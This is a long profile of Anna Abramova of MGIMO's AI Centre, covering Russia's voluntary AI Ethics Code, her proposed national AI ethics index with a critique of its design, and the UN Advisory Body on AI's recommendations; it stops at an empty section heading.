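# Anna Abramova on AI ethics and international AI governance

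## Abramova's career and the MGIMO AI Centre

Anna Abramova is a Russian economist who directs the AI Centre at MGIMO, the Moscow university that belongs to Russia's foreign ministry. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named her to his High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 officials, academics and company executives who were to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists her as the only member from Russia, compared with three from the United States and two from China. Much of the public record about her comes from her own centre.

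### From digital trade to AI

Abramova came to AI from trade and development economics. According to the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, she holds a PhD in international economics and had by then spent 15 years researching and teaching digital trade, development aid and the governance of technology. She consulted for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and contributed to its *Information Economy Report* of 2012 and its *Digital Economy Reports* of 2019 and 2021. It is unclear how much of each report she drafted. She also wrote chapters of a manual for the World Bank on official development assistance, the aid that governments give to poorer countries.

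In December 2020, Abramova moderated a conference session in Moscow at which Pilar Fajarnes, an UNCTAD economist, spoke about trade in data. Fajarnes warned that many countries may end up supplying raw data to global digital platforms and then paying for the AI systems that companies built with those data, according to the summary in MGIMO University's *AI Global Dimension* (2021). Abramova has since worked on related questions. She helped to prepare a report on the "AI divide" in manufacturing, which the UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, published in December 2024. The MGIMO AI Centre describes the report as dealing with how developing countries can become more competitive and export more. In October 2025, Abramova gave a talk in Beijing on what global AI regulation means for trade policy, the MGIMO AI Centre (2025) reported.

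Abramova entered AI policy through committees. She joined the group that worked on classifying AI systems within ONE AI, a network of experts who advise the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. The biography on the MGIMO AI Centre's site also lists her as a member of Russia's National Committee for AI and of Russian delegations to UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in which Russia lost its membership in March 2022. The UN's biography mentions neither the delegations nor the National Committee, but both biographies list her as a member of Russia's national commission for UNESCO and of the commission for the AI Ethics Code, the country's voluntary code for civilian AI. The delegations matter for reading her later statements because a delegate speaks for a government, while an expert on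 an advisory panel is there for what she knows. Abramova has done both kinds of work, sometimes on the same subject.

### The foreign ministry's university

MGIMO is short for Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and the university's official title includes the ministry's name. A promotional article in Lokmat Times, *MGIMO, TV BRICS seal agreement to promote Russian education, cultural diplomacy globally*, lists 115 degree programmes, 56 foreign languages and 14 research centres at the university. ICT.Moscow's *Big Data Analysis Platform to be Launched in MGIMO* (2021) reports that in September 2021 MGIMO agreed with a computing institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences to build a platform for analysing data on international relations. Students and young researchers were to use it to work on applied problems for the ministry. As far as the announcement shows, the project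 was not the AI Centre's, but it is an example of the university's research ties to the ministry.

Abramova has directed the Centre since it opened. She also heads MGIMO's Department of Digital Economy and Artificial Intelligence, is an associate professor of international economic relations, and supervises a master's programme in AI. On 23 June 2025 President Vladimir Putin awarded her a Presidential Certificate of Honour, a state commendation, for a "significant contribution to the implementation of socially important projects". The citation does not mention AI, but the MGIMO AI Centre (2025) connected the award with her work on digital technology and international cooperation. The certificate is good evidence of her standing with the Russian state, but readers can learn very little about her ideas from it.

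### The MGIMO AI Centre

MGIMO founded the Centre in October 2021, but Abramova's department was already active in the field. It had organised the December 2020 conference, which brought together Russian ministries and officials from the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO. The Centre's stated purpose is to promote partnerships in information technology, study the field and build networks with its key people and organisations. In *Driving Positive Change* (2024), a press release on joining a UNIDO alliance for AI in industry, the Centre's staff say one of their main lines of research is tools for assessing AI, including its ethics, that would work both nationally and internationally. Other lines are AI regulation, AI business and digital trade. "We wish to contribute to development of AI global regulation," Abramova said in the same release.

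At least part of the Centre's money is public. It credits some of its work to Priority 2030, a state programme for universities that Russia launched in 2021 under its Ministry of Science and Higher Education, according to *Boosting AI Research* (2021) by MEPhI, a nuclear research university in Moscow. *AI ethics in education*, one of the works credited to the programme, reviews the risks of AI in teaching and recommends how to develop the law on it. The Centre also credits the programme for a session that Abramova moderated at a convention of Russian international relations scholars, according to MGIMO AI Centre's *Events of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at MGIMO*. The notices don't list any sums, so the state's share of the Centre's budget is unknown. ADV, a Russian communications group, supports the master's programme, which MGIMO developed jointly with the Moscow Institute of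 Physics and Technology, and Abramova's department is named after the group.

The Centre also trains working diplomats. Its staff built a course, *AI for Diplomats of Central Eurasia*, with the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for telecommunications) and a regional body of communications administrations. Abramova is the course's academic supervisor. The course is based on the view that diplomats now need both to help negotiate rules for AI and to use it safely in their own work. Lectures on regulation, technical standards and the technology market alternate with exercises in sorting information, drafting documents, working across languages and checking AI output, with particular attention to confidentiality, bias and human oversight. In remarks at a UN-backed AI summit in 2026, which the Centre published, Abramova argued that short professional courses can build on a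 degree but cannot replace the basic knowledge that only a university provides.

Abramova's own writing on AI in international relations includes about five pages, written with Anna Sytnik and Alexandra Ulanova, in a Russian volume by Zinovieva, Tsvetkova and colleagues, *«Цифра» и искусственный интеллект на службе дипломатии* ("Digital technology and artificial intelligence in the service of diplomacy"). The volume's editor, Elena Zinovieva, distinguishes digital technology as a tool that diplomats use, as a subject they negotiate, and as a new environment in which they work. Abramova's contribution falls under negotiation and covers how AI regulation came onto the international agenda. Zinovieva's introduction, which Abramova did not sign, describes a struggle for primacy in writing the rules for AI and is much more combative than a survey of regulation needs to be.

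### Soft law and the UNESCO Recommendation

Most of the rules that Abramova and her colleagues study are soft law, meaning principles, codes and recommendations that guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce. At her session in December 2020, Jan Kleijssen, then a director at the Council of Europe, objected that courts do not use ethical standards for AI to protect people, because the standards are not binding, and that such standards give businesses no legal protection either. According to MGIMO University, the Council of Europe had therefore set up a committee to prepare legal standards. Clara Neppel of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, described an approach between ethical principles and law. The IEEE had begun to turn principles into technical standards and had launched a certification programme with criteria for auditing a system's transparency, accountability and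 algorithmic bias.

There is still a case for soft law, because legislation on AI is hard to write and governments agree more readily to a text that commits them to little. A non-binding text may also lead to firmer rules later, if lawmakers borrow from it or a standards body builds on it.

The chief example at the global level is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation), which the organisation's member states adopted in November 2021 after two years of preparation. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, summarises its contents. Governments are to apply ethical standards at every stage of an AI system's life, from research to commercial use, and to act in 11 policy areas. Among these are:

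- managing data with respect for privacy and human rights, and keeping the data representative;
- limiting the energy use and carbon footprint of AI;
- removing gender bias from AI systems and bringing more women into their development;
- teaching people about the ethics of AI;
- using AI to improve public health.

None of this is compulsory. UNESCO's conventions bind the states that ratify them, but its recommendations need no ratification and create no legally enforceable duties. UNESCO relies on assessment instead. According to Pankova, it published two tools in August 2023. The Readiness Assessment Methodology measures how well prepared a country is, looking at its laws, society, science, economy and infrastructure, so that UNESCO can fit its help to the country's needs. A government that scores badly faces some embarrassment and perhaps an offer of advice. The Ethical Impact Assessment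 lets buyers of AI systems check a product against the UNESCO Recommendation before they pay for it.

### What her colleagues have published

*Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation Forum in the Agenda of Global Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* is the Centre's paper closest to Abramova's background in trade. APEC is a forum of Pacific Rim economies that includes Russia, China and the United States. The paper is about APEC's approach to AI rules and how far other international bodies and individual members influence it. The published summary gives only these questions and no findings.

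Andrey Ignatyev, a researcher at the Centre, examines the politics of soft law further in *AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* (2022). He doubts that anyone can devise an "ethical scale" for AI that the whole world would accept. Engineers can measure a system's reliability, but any score for its ethics will depend on what the researcher or regulator already believes ethics to be. In his discussion of fairness, individual fairness means treating everyone alike, while group fairness means that outcomes should not differ systematically between, say, men and women. Group fairness may require treating people differently, and countries disagree about when that is acceptable. Ignatyev concludes that questions of fairness can be answered only for a particular system used for a particular purpose.

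He argues that the core of today's soft law comes from Western research, and that international organisations draw mainly on scholars at well-known Western universities or people close to large technology companies. Ethical monitoring could then be used against commercial competitors, since whoever sets the standards can meet them more easily. He proposes that Russia develop its own concept of AI ethics and promote it abroad, after which countries could harmonise basic standards from clear national positions. He adds that this would help Russian companies sell their products, although he objects when others mix ethics with market advantage.

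The argument about scales is stronger than the one about the West. Ignatyev offers no count of authors or documents to support his claim of Western dominance, and in the same passage he lists Chinese corporations among the sources of this "Western" research. He also notes that Latin American and African states began to join the debate in about 2019. His scepticism is also hard to reconcile with his own centre's work. The MGIMO AI Centre records that in May 2022 it published a proposal, co-written by Abramova, for an index to assess AI ethics in different countries, which would need a common scale.

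Both the national and the universal tendencies were evident at a conference the Centre held on 27 October 2023, the day after Guterres announced the Advisory Body. It covered how countries were putting the UNESCO Recommendation into practice. The foreign ministry co-organised it, along with Russia's commission for UNESCO and the Russian committee of a UNESCO information programme. It opened with a written greeting from the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who called for "a common regulatory environment". The speakers in Pankova's account came from Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Morocco and Jamaica. Her account does not include the OECD and Council of Europe officials who had addressed Abramova's session three years earlier.

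Much of the discussion was practical. Valeria Sokolchik, a bioethicist from Minsk, described a pilot survey of Belarusian health care specialists. Old problems such as informed consent and data confidentiality had persisted in a new form, and AI had added the question of who makes a medical decision and who is responsible for it. M. M. Tynystanova of the Kyrgyz National University wanted Kyrgyzstan to prioritize a national AI strategy and more training. Jacques Manukyan of Yerevan State University thought AI was unlikely to replace diplomats but worried that students who rely on it may never learn diplomacy.

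The Russian speakers did not quite agree on how soft the rules should stay. Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the commission for the AI Ethics Code, was proud that ethics had become almost the dominant way of regulating AI in Russia, with the law supplying only a base. Sofia Zakharova, from the presidential administration, expected the next step to be certification of AI systems for safety and ethics, some of it mandatory. Pankova attributes no remarks to Abramova, so the conference is evidence of whom her centre associates with and which questions it considers worth asking. Her own position has to be inferred from her papers and her work on the Code.

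## Her work on AI ethics: Russia's national code and a proposed country index

Abramova helps run the AI Ethics Code, a soft-law document with well over a thousand signatories. She and two colleagues have also designed the AI ethics index, a tool for measuring soft law that scores countries on AI ethics. The index still seems to be a proposal.

### What the Code covers

Leading Russian technology companies signed the Code in 2021. Its Russian text sets out principles for "AI actors", including developers who train a system, customers who buy it, experts who test it and officials who write rules for it. The term also covers foreign firms that operate in Russia or serve people there. The Code is voluntary, applies only to civilian AI, and covers only ethical questions that Russian law and technical regulations do not already settle.

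The code's central principle is that people, with their rights and freedoms, are the highest value. Developers should try to foresee harm to people's cognitive abilities and should not build systems that cause it on purpose. They should make sure their data and algorithms do not lead to deliberate discrimination. A person or a company must always answer for what an AI system does, and nobody may hand a moral choice to the system.

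Many clauses give developers considerable discretion. The word "deliberate" leaves out most biased results, which usually come from skewed data rather than anyone's intent. A company that openly declares different rules for different groups of users is not discriminating under the Code, even if it sorts users by age or sex. Certification is voluntary, so the mandatory certification that Zakharova expected in 2023 would go beyond the Code. For critical systems, an assessment by a neutral third party is "welcome" in special cases, provided it does not endanger the system's security or the developer's trade secrets.

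The Code is firmer on "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities. Under a heading about recursive self-improvement (AI systems that make themselves more capable), developers are to cooperate to find out how such systems might arise and prevent the threats they pose, and the state is to control the use of the technology. The Code contains no test for when a system becomes "strong", so it is hard to know when this clause would apply.

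### Signatories, ethics officers and the Commission

An organisation joins by applying to a national Commission, which keeps a public register. It then appoints an ethics officer, ideally within two months, to put the Code into practice and act as the organisation's contact. It may also set up an internal ethics commission for disputed questions. The AI Alliance, the association that developed the Code, runs the Commission's secretariat. The Code sets no penalty for signatories who ignore it, but those who grant support to an organisation may consider its membership and conduct under the Code, which gives organisations an incentive to join.

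The Code's official website, *AI Ethics Code*, gives a total of 1,294 signatories. This figure is undated but is the highest available; Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) put the number at over 900, including more than 50 international companies. Growth has come partly from mass signings. At one technology congress, 423 organisations joined when the total had only recently passed 400. They are unlikely to have all reviewed their AI systems first, so the total is better evidence of the Code's reach than of its effect.

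The website lists 23 members of the Commission. Neznamov, the chairman, works for the bank Sberbank, and other members come from the technology company Yandex, the telecoms operators MTS and Beeline, universities and the legal profession. Companies covered by the Code therefore help to interpret it. Users can send in questions, and the Commission publishes its answers. In one answer, it said that telling people when they are dealing with AI is desirable, but that requiring this in every case would go too far. The Code recommends disclosure where human rights or critical areas of life are at stake.

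The Commission has seven working groups. Four deal with medicine, education, justice and journalism. The others collect best practices, assess how well signatories carry out the Code, and develop methods for assessing the risks and humanitarian impact of AI systems.

### Abramova's working group

Abramova co-leads the group on risk and humanitarian impact with Daria Chirva of ITMO University. The group's eight members include employees of Sberbank, Yandex and MTS. Abramova also belongs to the group on best practices.

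The rest of the Code depends heavily on her group's subject. Under the Code's "risk-oriented approach", the attention developers give to ethics should be proportional to the risk a system creates, based on both the likelihood and the potential size of any harm. Without a method for estimating risk, two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same product and both claim to be following the Code. The Code therefore recommends developing such a method.

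The group does not appear to have published a risk method. The website links to documents from the groups on best practices and effectiveness, but lists none from Abramova's. A draft ethics code for AI in education, dated November 2025, still leaves the procedure for judging AI's effects on people in that field to be defined. The group may have worked on documents that the Commission issued in its own name, but the public record does not show what Abramova contributed to them.

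In November 2023, the Commission as a whole published recommendations on the transparency of algorithms, which divide disclosure into stages: what a developer reveals at the outset, what it adds as new information appears, and what it tells a potential customer deciding whether a system is suitable. The Commission also published *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), edited by Neznamov, which reviews 42 ethical issues, including data privacy, digital imitations of people and responsibility for the use of AI.

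Abramova also sits on the *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, which brings together members of the Commission, Orthodox priests, a rabbi and a mufti. The council's stated aim is harmony between technological progress and "the spiritual foundations of society", which is a different starting point from risk assessment. Abramova's own published work on AI ethics is much closer to economics than to theology.

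### Ethics without hard restrictions

According to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova took part in the AI Journey conference*, Abramova told the Russian AI conference in November 2022 that ethics was becoming "a foundational value" for the industry's further development, and that the field therefore needed forums to discuss present and future problems. Her session covered bias, trust, responsibility and how to minimise harm to people in accidents with self-driving cars, but the notice does not record her views on these topics. Her quoted remark supports discussion but does not address what should happen when discussion fails to change a company's behaviour.

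Her Centre took a more definite view in its 2022 report. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* summarises the report, which follows the debate through doctrines, codes of ethics and business opinion as they developed. Abramova gave the introductory speech when the Centre presented the report, but the published material does not name her as its author. The report's slides describe developers as wanting a balanced approach that puts people at the centre without hard restrictions on the technology. Codes of ethics, such as the Russian and Chinese ones, are meant to provide that balance.

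This is probably an accurate account of what developers want, but it is a weaker argument for light rules, because an industry's preference for them is not evidence that they protect the public. According to the same slides, businesses have no shared understanding of what "responsible" AI is. That is a reason to write a code, but it also means that companies can sign the same text and interpret it differently.

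### Can a voluntary code be applied?

Olga Savvina, a philosopher at RUDN University in Moscow, doubts that codes of this kind can achieve their aims. In *Ethical codes of AI development and use* (2025), she compares the Russian Code with the UNESCO Recommendation, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California. She finds that all four defend human rights, the good of humanity, and diversity without discrimination.

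Savvina first argues that morality has no sanctions, so people will break ethical codes more often than laws. She accepts this as normal, because a code also declares values and guides a profession. But she thinks its rules must at least be possible to follow. A code for military pilots, for example, would hardly forbid every action that could kill someone. She thinks AI codes that promise benefits for all humanity are similarly unrealistic, since humanity is divided and often at war. Her example is SMASH, an aiming system for small arms that Israel has used in Gaza. It tracks a target that the operator has chosen and fires when a hit is most likely.

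Savvina gives the Russian Code some credit because it is the only one of the four that mentions the limit to non-military uses, which narrows its scope but at least acknowledges that military AI exists. She also makes a Marxist argument that AI cannot benefit everyone while capitalism lasts, because rich economies depend on exploiting poorer ones. She concludes that such codes can work only with serious reservations, and that internationally they can perhaps work only among allies.

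Her most useful point is about sanctions. The Marxist argument would count against almost any rule on AI, binding or not, so it cannot show that voluntary codes are worse than laws. She is also mistaken on a detail when she writes that the Russian Code does not mention human rights as such. Its opening principle names a person's rights and freedoms as the highest value.

Supporters of the Code defend its usefulness by pointing to its institutions. In a promotional article published ahead of a signing ceremony, Global Digital Forum calls it one of the world's most "practically applicable" ethical documents and cites its ethics officers, working groups, guidelines on recommender systems and autonomous transport, and a separate code for healthcare. These make the general principles more specific, but the article gives no case in which the Code led a company to change or withdraw a system.

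Abramova's own MGIMO AI Centre surveyed 80 IT companies in Moscow and the surrounding region and presented the results in November 2024. Its *Assessment of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence* reports that 49% of the small and medium-sized firms did not know the Code, and 82.5% set aside no money for ethics. Most were using AI, with 60% having carried out one to three projects a year.

The Centre found its companies through newsletters, industry events and personal contacts, so they do not represent Russian business as a whole. Firms reached this way are probably better connected than most, so ignorance of the Code could be even more common elsewhere. The Centre blames a lack of resources and regulatory incentives, and recommends grants, training and rewards for helping to develop standards. These measures would keep the approach soft, but by recommending them the Centre in effect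 admits that a code alone had not reached many of the firms it was meant to guide.

### How the AI ethics index works

The index is the most detailed statement of Abramova's thinking on AI ethics, though she wrote it with two co-authors. In *AI Ethics Assessment at National and International Levels*, Abramova, Ryzhkova and Tserekh (2022) argue that existing country rankings cover the technical and economic sides of AI but leave out ethics. They base their alternative on the UNESCO Recommendation and on the OECD's principles and system for classifying AI. Their index is meant to show how ready countries are for the social and regulatory challenges of AI, and where they need help.

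The design starts with four stakeholders, each with its own groups of indicators: government, business, civil society and research centres. The government groups include state policy and financial support for AI ethics, and the business groups include transparency and private investment. The civil society groups are the work of non-governmental organisations and public events. Research centres have groups for publications, researchers and intellectual property, among others. A last set applies to everyone. The authors count 19 groups in all. The paper lists 22, but three of them appear twice, under different stakeholders.

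In simplified notation, a country's score is:

**Score = Σ γ × (S + L + R + T + E)**

S is the stakeholder's "significance", L is its AI literacy, R is its investment in research and development, T is its information and communication technology, and E is its use of AI in education. Each stakeholder's score is the sum of these five terms multiplied by a weight, γ, and the country's score is the total for all four stakeholders.

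Significance is itself the product of a measure of what a stakeholder does for AI ethics and a weight that reflects, among other things, the interests of national strategy. Since γ also reflects national strategy, a country's priorities enter the score twice.

Four further papers by the same authors, also from 2022, detail parts of the design: *Key Subindexes: Government and State Policy*, *Key Subindexes: Business*, *Research Centres and Think Tank* and *Key Subindexes: AI Literacy*. All four rely on surveys of experts. Each expert gives an indicator a weight for its importance and a value for its effect on one of five factors (cost, the time an IT project takes, product quality, the environment and security). The indicator's score on that factor is the weight multiplied by the value, averaged across the experts.

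Abramova and colleagues chose this method over brainstorming, analysis of strengths and weaknesses, cause-and-effect charts, and the Delphi method. In their version of Delphi, experts answer an anonymous survey, a second group considers the results, the participants meet to discuss them, and the survey is then repeated. They rejected Delphi for government because it takes too long, and they describe an open expert survey as a compromise between cost, time and depth. In the business paper, though, they call Delphi relevant and feasible.

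An open survey is cheaper but not anonymous. Officials who have to assess the ethics of a government's AI policy under their own names have an obvious reason to be generous. This matters less for questions such as how many university courses there are.

### What the weights can do

An example with invented numbers, in which only government and business count, shows how much depends on γ. Country A's five terms add up to 3.5 for government and 2.0 for business, while Country B's add up to 2.5 and 3.0.

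| Weight on government | Weight on business | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.45 | 2.85 |

The leader changes between the two rows even though nothing about either country does. When the weights add up to one, A leads if government has more than half the weight, and B leads if business does. The paper lets the weights reflect national strategies. If each country used the weights that suited it, A would report 3.05 and B 2.85, and the two figures would no longer measure the same thing.

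This flexibility has a reasonable motive, since national weights are one way to address Ignatyev's doubts about a universal ethical scale. Such weights would do little harm if a government used the index only to track its own progress. An international ranking would require either a common set of weights or results published under several sets.

### Weaknesses in the design

The terms in the sum are measured in different ways. Investment is in money, literacy might be a test result or a share of the population, and significance comes from expert opinion. The papers do not explain how to normalise the terms, or put them on a common scale, before adding them. If R were in millions of dollars and L a share between zero and one, investment would determine almost the whole score. Index designers usually solve this by rescaling every indicator, for instance from 0 to 1. Dividing by population or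 the size of the economy would also keep large countries from scoring highest on size alone.

A step is also missing between the surveys and the country score. The expert formula produces five averages for each indicator, one for each factor. The papers contain no rule for combining these averages, or for merging many indicators into the single term S. Two teams with identical survey answers could therefore calculate different scores.

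It is often unclear whether a higher number on an indicator is better. The framework paper describes "AI ethical cases" for government and business as examples of ethics in practice, so more would presumably be better. In the paper on research centres, however, the indicators include cases that staff noticed by accident and appeals to the authorities to resolve problems. A rise in these could mean that AI is causing more harm or that researchers are getting better at spotting it. Other indicators mostly measure size or effort, so a state could score well on them without treating anyone more fairly. The business paper lists a company's capital and revenue under "AI ethics employers", and the government paper counts programmes, budgets and regulatory initiatives.

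The five impact factors raise a similar doubt. Cost, time and quality are standard concerns in IT project management. Security and the environment are closer to ethics, but the list omits privacy, fairness and human dignity, which are central to the UNESCO Recommendation on which the index is supposed to be based. Many indicator groups do include "compliance with the ethical requirements of UNESCO", but the papers do not explain how an expert should measure it.

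The government paper also suggests that the Russian Code's ethics officers, Commission and working groups could help support that part of the index and future national statistics. Abramova would then be measuring, in part, a system she helps run. This would be easier to defend if the index assessed what such bodies achieve rather than just recording that they exist.

### The authors' own caveats and the missing scores

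Abramova and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the index. International databases have plenty of data on education and infrastructure but too little on AI ethics, so researchers would need new national statistics and surveys of individual companies. Cultures differ in how they see AI and its place in society, which makes it harder for stakeholders to agree. Governments will also keep some parts of the AI sector out of surveys for national security reasons. The index would therefore probably miss some of the uses that the Code also excludes and that Savvina thinks ethicists should stop avoiding.

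The follow-up papers also caution that data on AI ethics research are "scarce" and that large corporations should not be compared with small firms. The paper on AI literacy warns that many countries have not yet solved problems with basic literacy, which people need in order to understand AI.

Abramova presented the index in September 2022 at a conference of the Russian Academy of Sciences' economics and mathematics institute and described it as a possible basis for assessing ethical impact. Since then the MGIMO AI Centre has worked mainly on the business part. The survey of Moscow firms drew on the index, and the Centre's *Elaboration of the methodological basis for calculation of subindex_business* describes a 2024 study of Russian organisations that develop or use AI. The paper lists groups of indicators such as transparency, cooperation and investment in ethics, but gives no score for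 Russia. The Centre does not appear to have published a total score for any country.

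## The UN Advisory Body on AI and her part in its report

Abramova joined the UN Advisory Body on AI the year after she designed her AI ethics index with two colleagues. The body's 39 members had to agree on recommendations for the whole world. They proposed seven new international institutions, and by July 2026 the UN had clearly set up two of them.

### How Guterres formed the Advisory Body

Guterres first proposed a UN advisory body on AI in 2020 and convened it on 26 October 2023 for 12 months. Its terms of reference, reprinted in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), called for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse the options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI.

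Governments nominated candidates, and others came through a public call. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the call and government nominations together produced over 2,000 nominations, and the members came from 33 countries. The terms of reference provided for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Guterres formally chose the members, but Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, reports that a senior UN official told journalists the office of Guterres's technology envoy had selected them, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. The envoy, Amandeep Gill, also sat on the Advisory Body. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika, a Google executive.

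All members served in a personal capacity, so Abramova did not formally represent Russia or her university, MGIMO, although MGIMO belongs to the Russian foreign ministry. Similarly, Manyika did not formally represent Google. When journalists asked about conflicts of interest, the UN official replied that impartiality would come about "organically" from putting various interests together. A mixed membership makes it harder for one interest to dominate, but outsiders can't tell whose interests influenced a particular compromise.

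### From interim report to final report

The Advisory Body first met online on 27 October 2023, the day of the MGIMO AI Centre's conference on the UNESCO Recommendation. It met in person in New York in December and published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the same month. The report contained five guiding principles, including that AI should be governed for the benefit of all and in line with international human rights law. It also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, from scanning for new developments at the "soft" end to enforcing norms at the "hard" end.

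Members then consulted for about five months. More than 500 experts took part in 18 "deep dives" on subjects such as education, data, and peace and security, and the members received over 250 written submissions. They met in Geneva in March 2024 and in Singapore in May. The consultations listed in the final report include one at MGIMO on 28 February 2024 and another at the Russian Internet Governance Forum in April. Abramova probably had some part in the MGIMO event, but the list doesn't include participants' names.

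The final report came out on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, at a summit in New York.

### Three gaps in how the world governs AI

According to the final report, there are hundreds of AI guides and principles, but countries take part unevenly, the efforts are poorly connected, and few promises lead to action.

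The evidence on representation is the clearest. The UN AI Advisory Body looked at seven international initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of Africa's 54. Russia is not among the 118, because it belongs to the G20, whose AI principles are in the sample. The sample leaves out the UNESCO Recommendation, so the figures don't measure participation in all international work on AI.

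The coordination gap exists between these initiatives and within the UN. The Advisory Body found 29 UN documents specifically about AI in fields such as health and education, none binding. Four standards bodies, including the IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union, had adopted three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but they had not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency".

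The implementation gap is about money and accountability. The Advisory Body found no global fund large enough to help poorer countries use AI, and estimated that one would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. The Advisory Body acknowledges in a footnote that this measure is imperfect, because most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

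### What the seven institutions would do

The Advisory Body recommended:

1. An international scientific panel of perhaps 30 to 50 experts, serving in a personal capacity. It would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and urgent reports on new dangers.
2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year, where governments, companies and civil society would compare their rules. Governments could voluntarily report AI incidents that had exceeded their capacity to respond.
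3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate their quality and find gaps.
4. A capacity development network of training centres linked to the UN. These would teach public officials about AI governance and give researchers access to computing power, data and trainers.
5. A global fund, drawing on public and private contributions, to pay for shared computing, testing tools and datasets in countries that could not otherwise afford them.
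6. A global data framework with common definitions and principles for AI training data. It would also promote model contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on terms the owners set.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other institutions and coordinate the UN's work on AI.

The UN AI Advisory Body expected its seven proposals to work together. For example, the panel's findings would inform the dialogue and the standards exchange, and the fund would give money to the training network. None of the proposals included the power to give orders to companies.

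### Severe risks and the decision against an agency

The Advisory Body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and instead grouped risks by whether they might harm individuals, societies, economies or the environment. It heard from people who feared that AI could cause human extinction, but did not judge how likely this was. Its report focuses on near-term risks.

It also commissioned a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that AI harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. The figure was 78% for damage to the reliability of information and 75% for states' use of AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were as worried about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems, including loss of human control. Experts from outside the UN's Western group of countries were more worried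 about this, with an average score of 3.28 out of five, compared with 2.95 for those inside it.

These answers are weak evidence of how severe the risk of losing control is in the long run, because the question covered only 18 months. The organisers also found many respondents through the UN's and the members' networks, so the sample may not reflect expert opinion as a whole.

The report is firmest on weapons. The UN AI Advisory Body opposed automating decisions to kill and wanted "red lines" against uses such as letting AI select and attack targets autonomously. It also backed the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but wanted the proposed AI office to concentrate on civilian uses.

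The Advisory Body considered recommending an agency that could monitor AI systems, investigate incidents and verify that countries met their obligations, but decided against it for now. It had not found enough justification for such powers in its consultations, governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and countries would first have to agree on treaty obligations for the agency to enforce.

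It also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model for governing AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive and hard to hide, and states control much of the material needed to build them. AI has far more uses, and private companies develop many of the most powerful systems.

The report lists developments that could change this decision: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. Until then, the scientific panel would keep watch. The Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. The report's own historical example adds to this concern, since international limits on chemical weapons began in 1899 but countries did not complete the present convention until 1993.

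### Is the report too weak?

Some of the organisations consulted wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth" that would do more than coordinate. Their criticism is serious because the Advisory Body's own report identifies reliance on voluntary compliance as one of the main faults of today's system, yet proposes institutions that governments and companies can ignore.

The Advisory Body answers that an enforcement agency was not achievable and would have had no agreed rules to enforce. Forums that most governments will accept can build the shared understanding needed for stronger rules later. The answer is reasonable on the agency, because one designed without states' support would never have operated. Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still make the decisive choices about AI in international forums, and that their commitments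 there remain soft law.

The criticism still holds in a narrower form, because the Advisory Body could have asked for more scrutiny without asking for an agency. Its report praises the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that has no founding treaty. The task force's members review one another's performance, and countries that ignore its recommendations suffer damage to their reputation. The interim report had listed peer review as a possible function, but none of the final recommendations sets up regular reviews of how countries govern AI.

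### What Abramova contributed

The final report lists Abramova among the members. The MGIMO AI Centre's *Final Report of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* counts her among the expert authors. Neither source credits her with a particular passage or recommendation. The proposals on data and on help for poorer countries are close to her earlier work on digital trade and development, but other members also knew these subjects, so the overlap is not evidence that she drafted them.

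The advisory body's members described the report as a "majority consensus" and affirmed broad agreement with its findings, but did not expect anyone to endorse every point. It is therefore unclear whether Abramova personally supported positions such as the red lines on weapons or the decision against an agency.

In a short comment in the Centre's notice, she predicted that the report's ideas would "inevitably" find their way, "in one way or another", into national laws and international documents. The notice also states that the report does not bind UN member states. Her view fits her work on the UNESCO Recommendation and the AI Ethics Code, which also cannot be enforced.

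### Presenting the report in Vienna and Moscow

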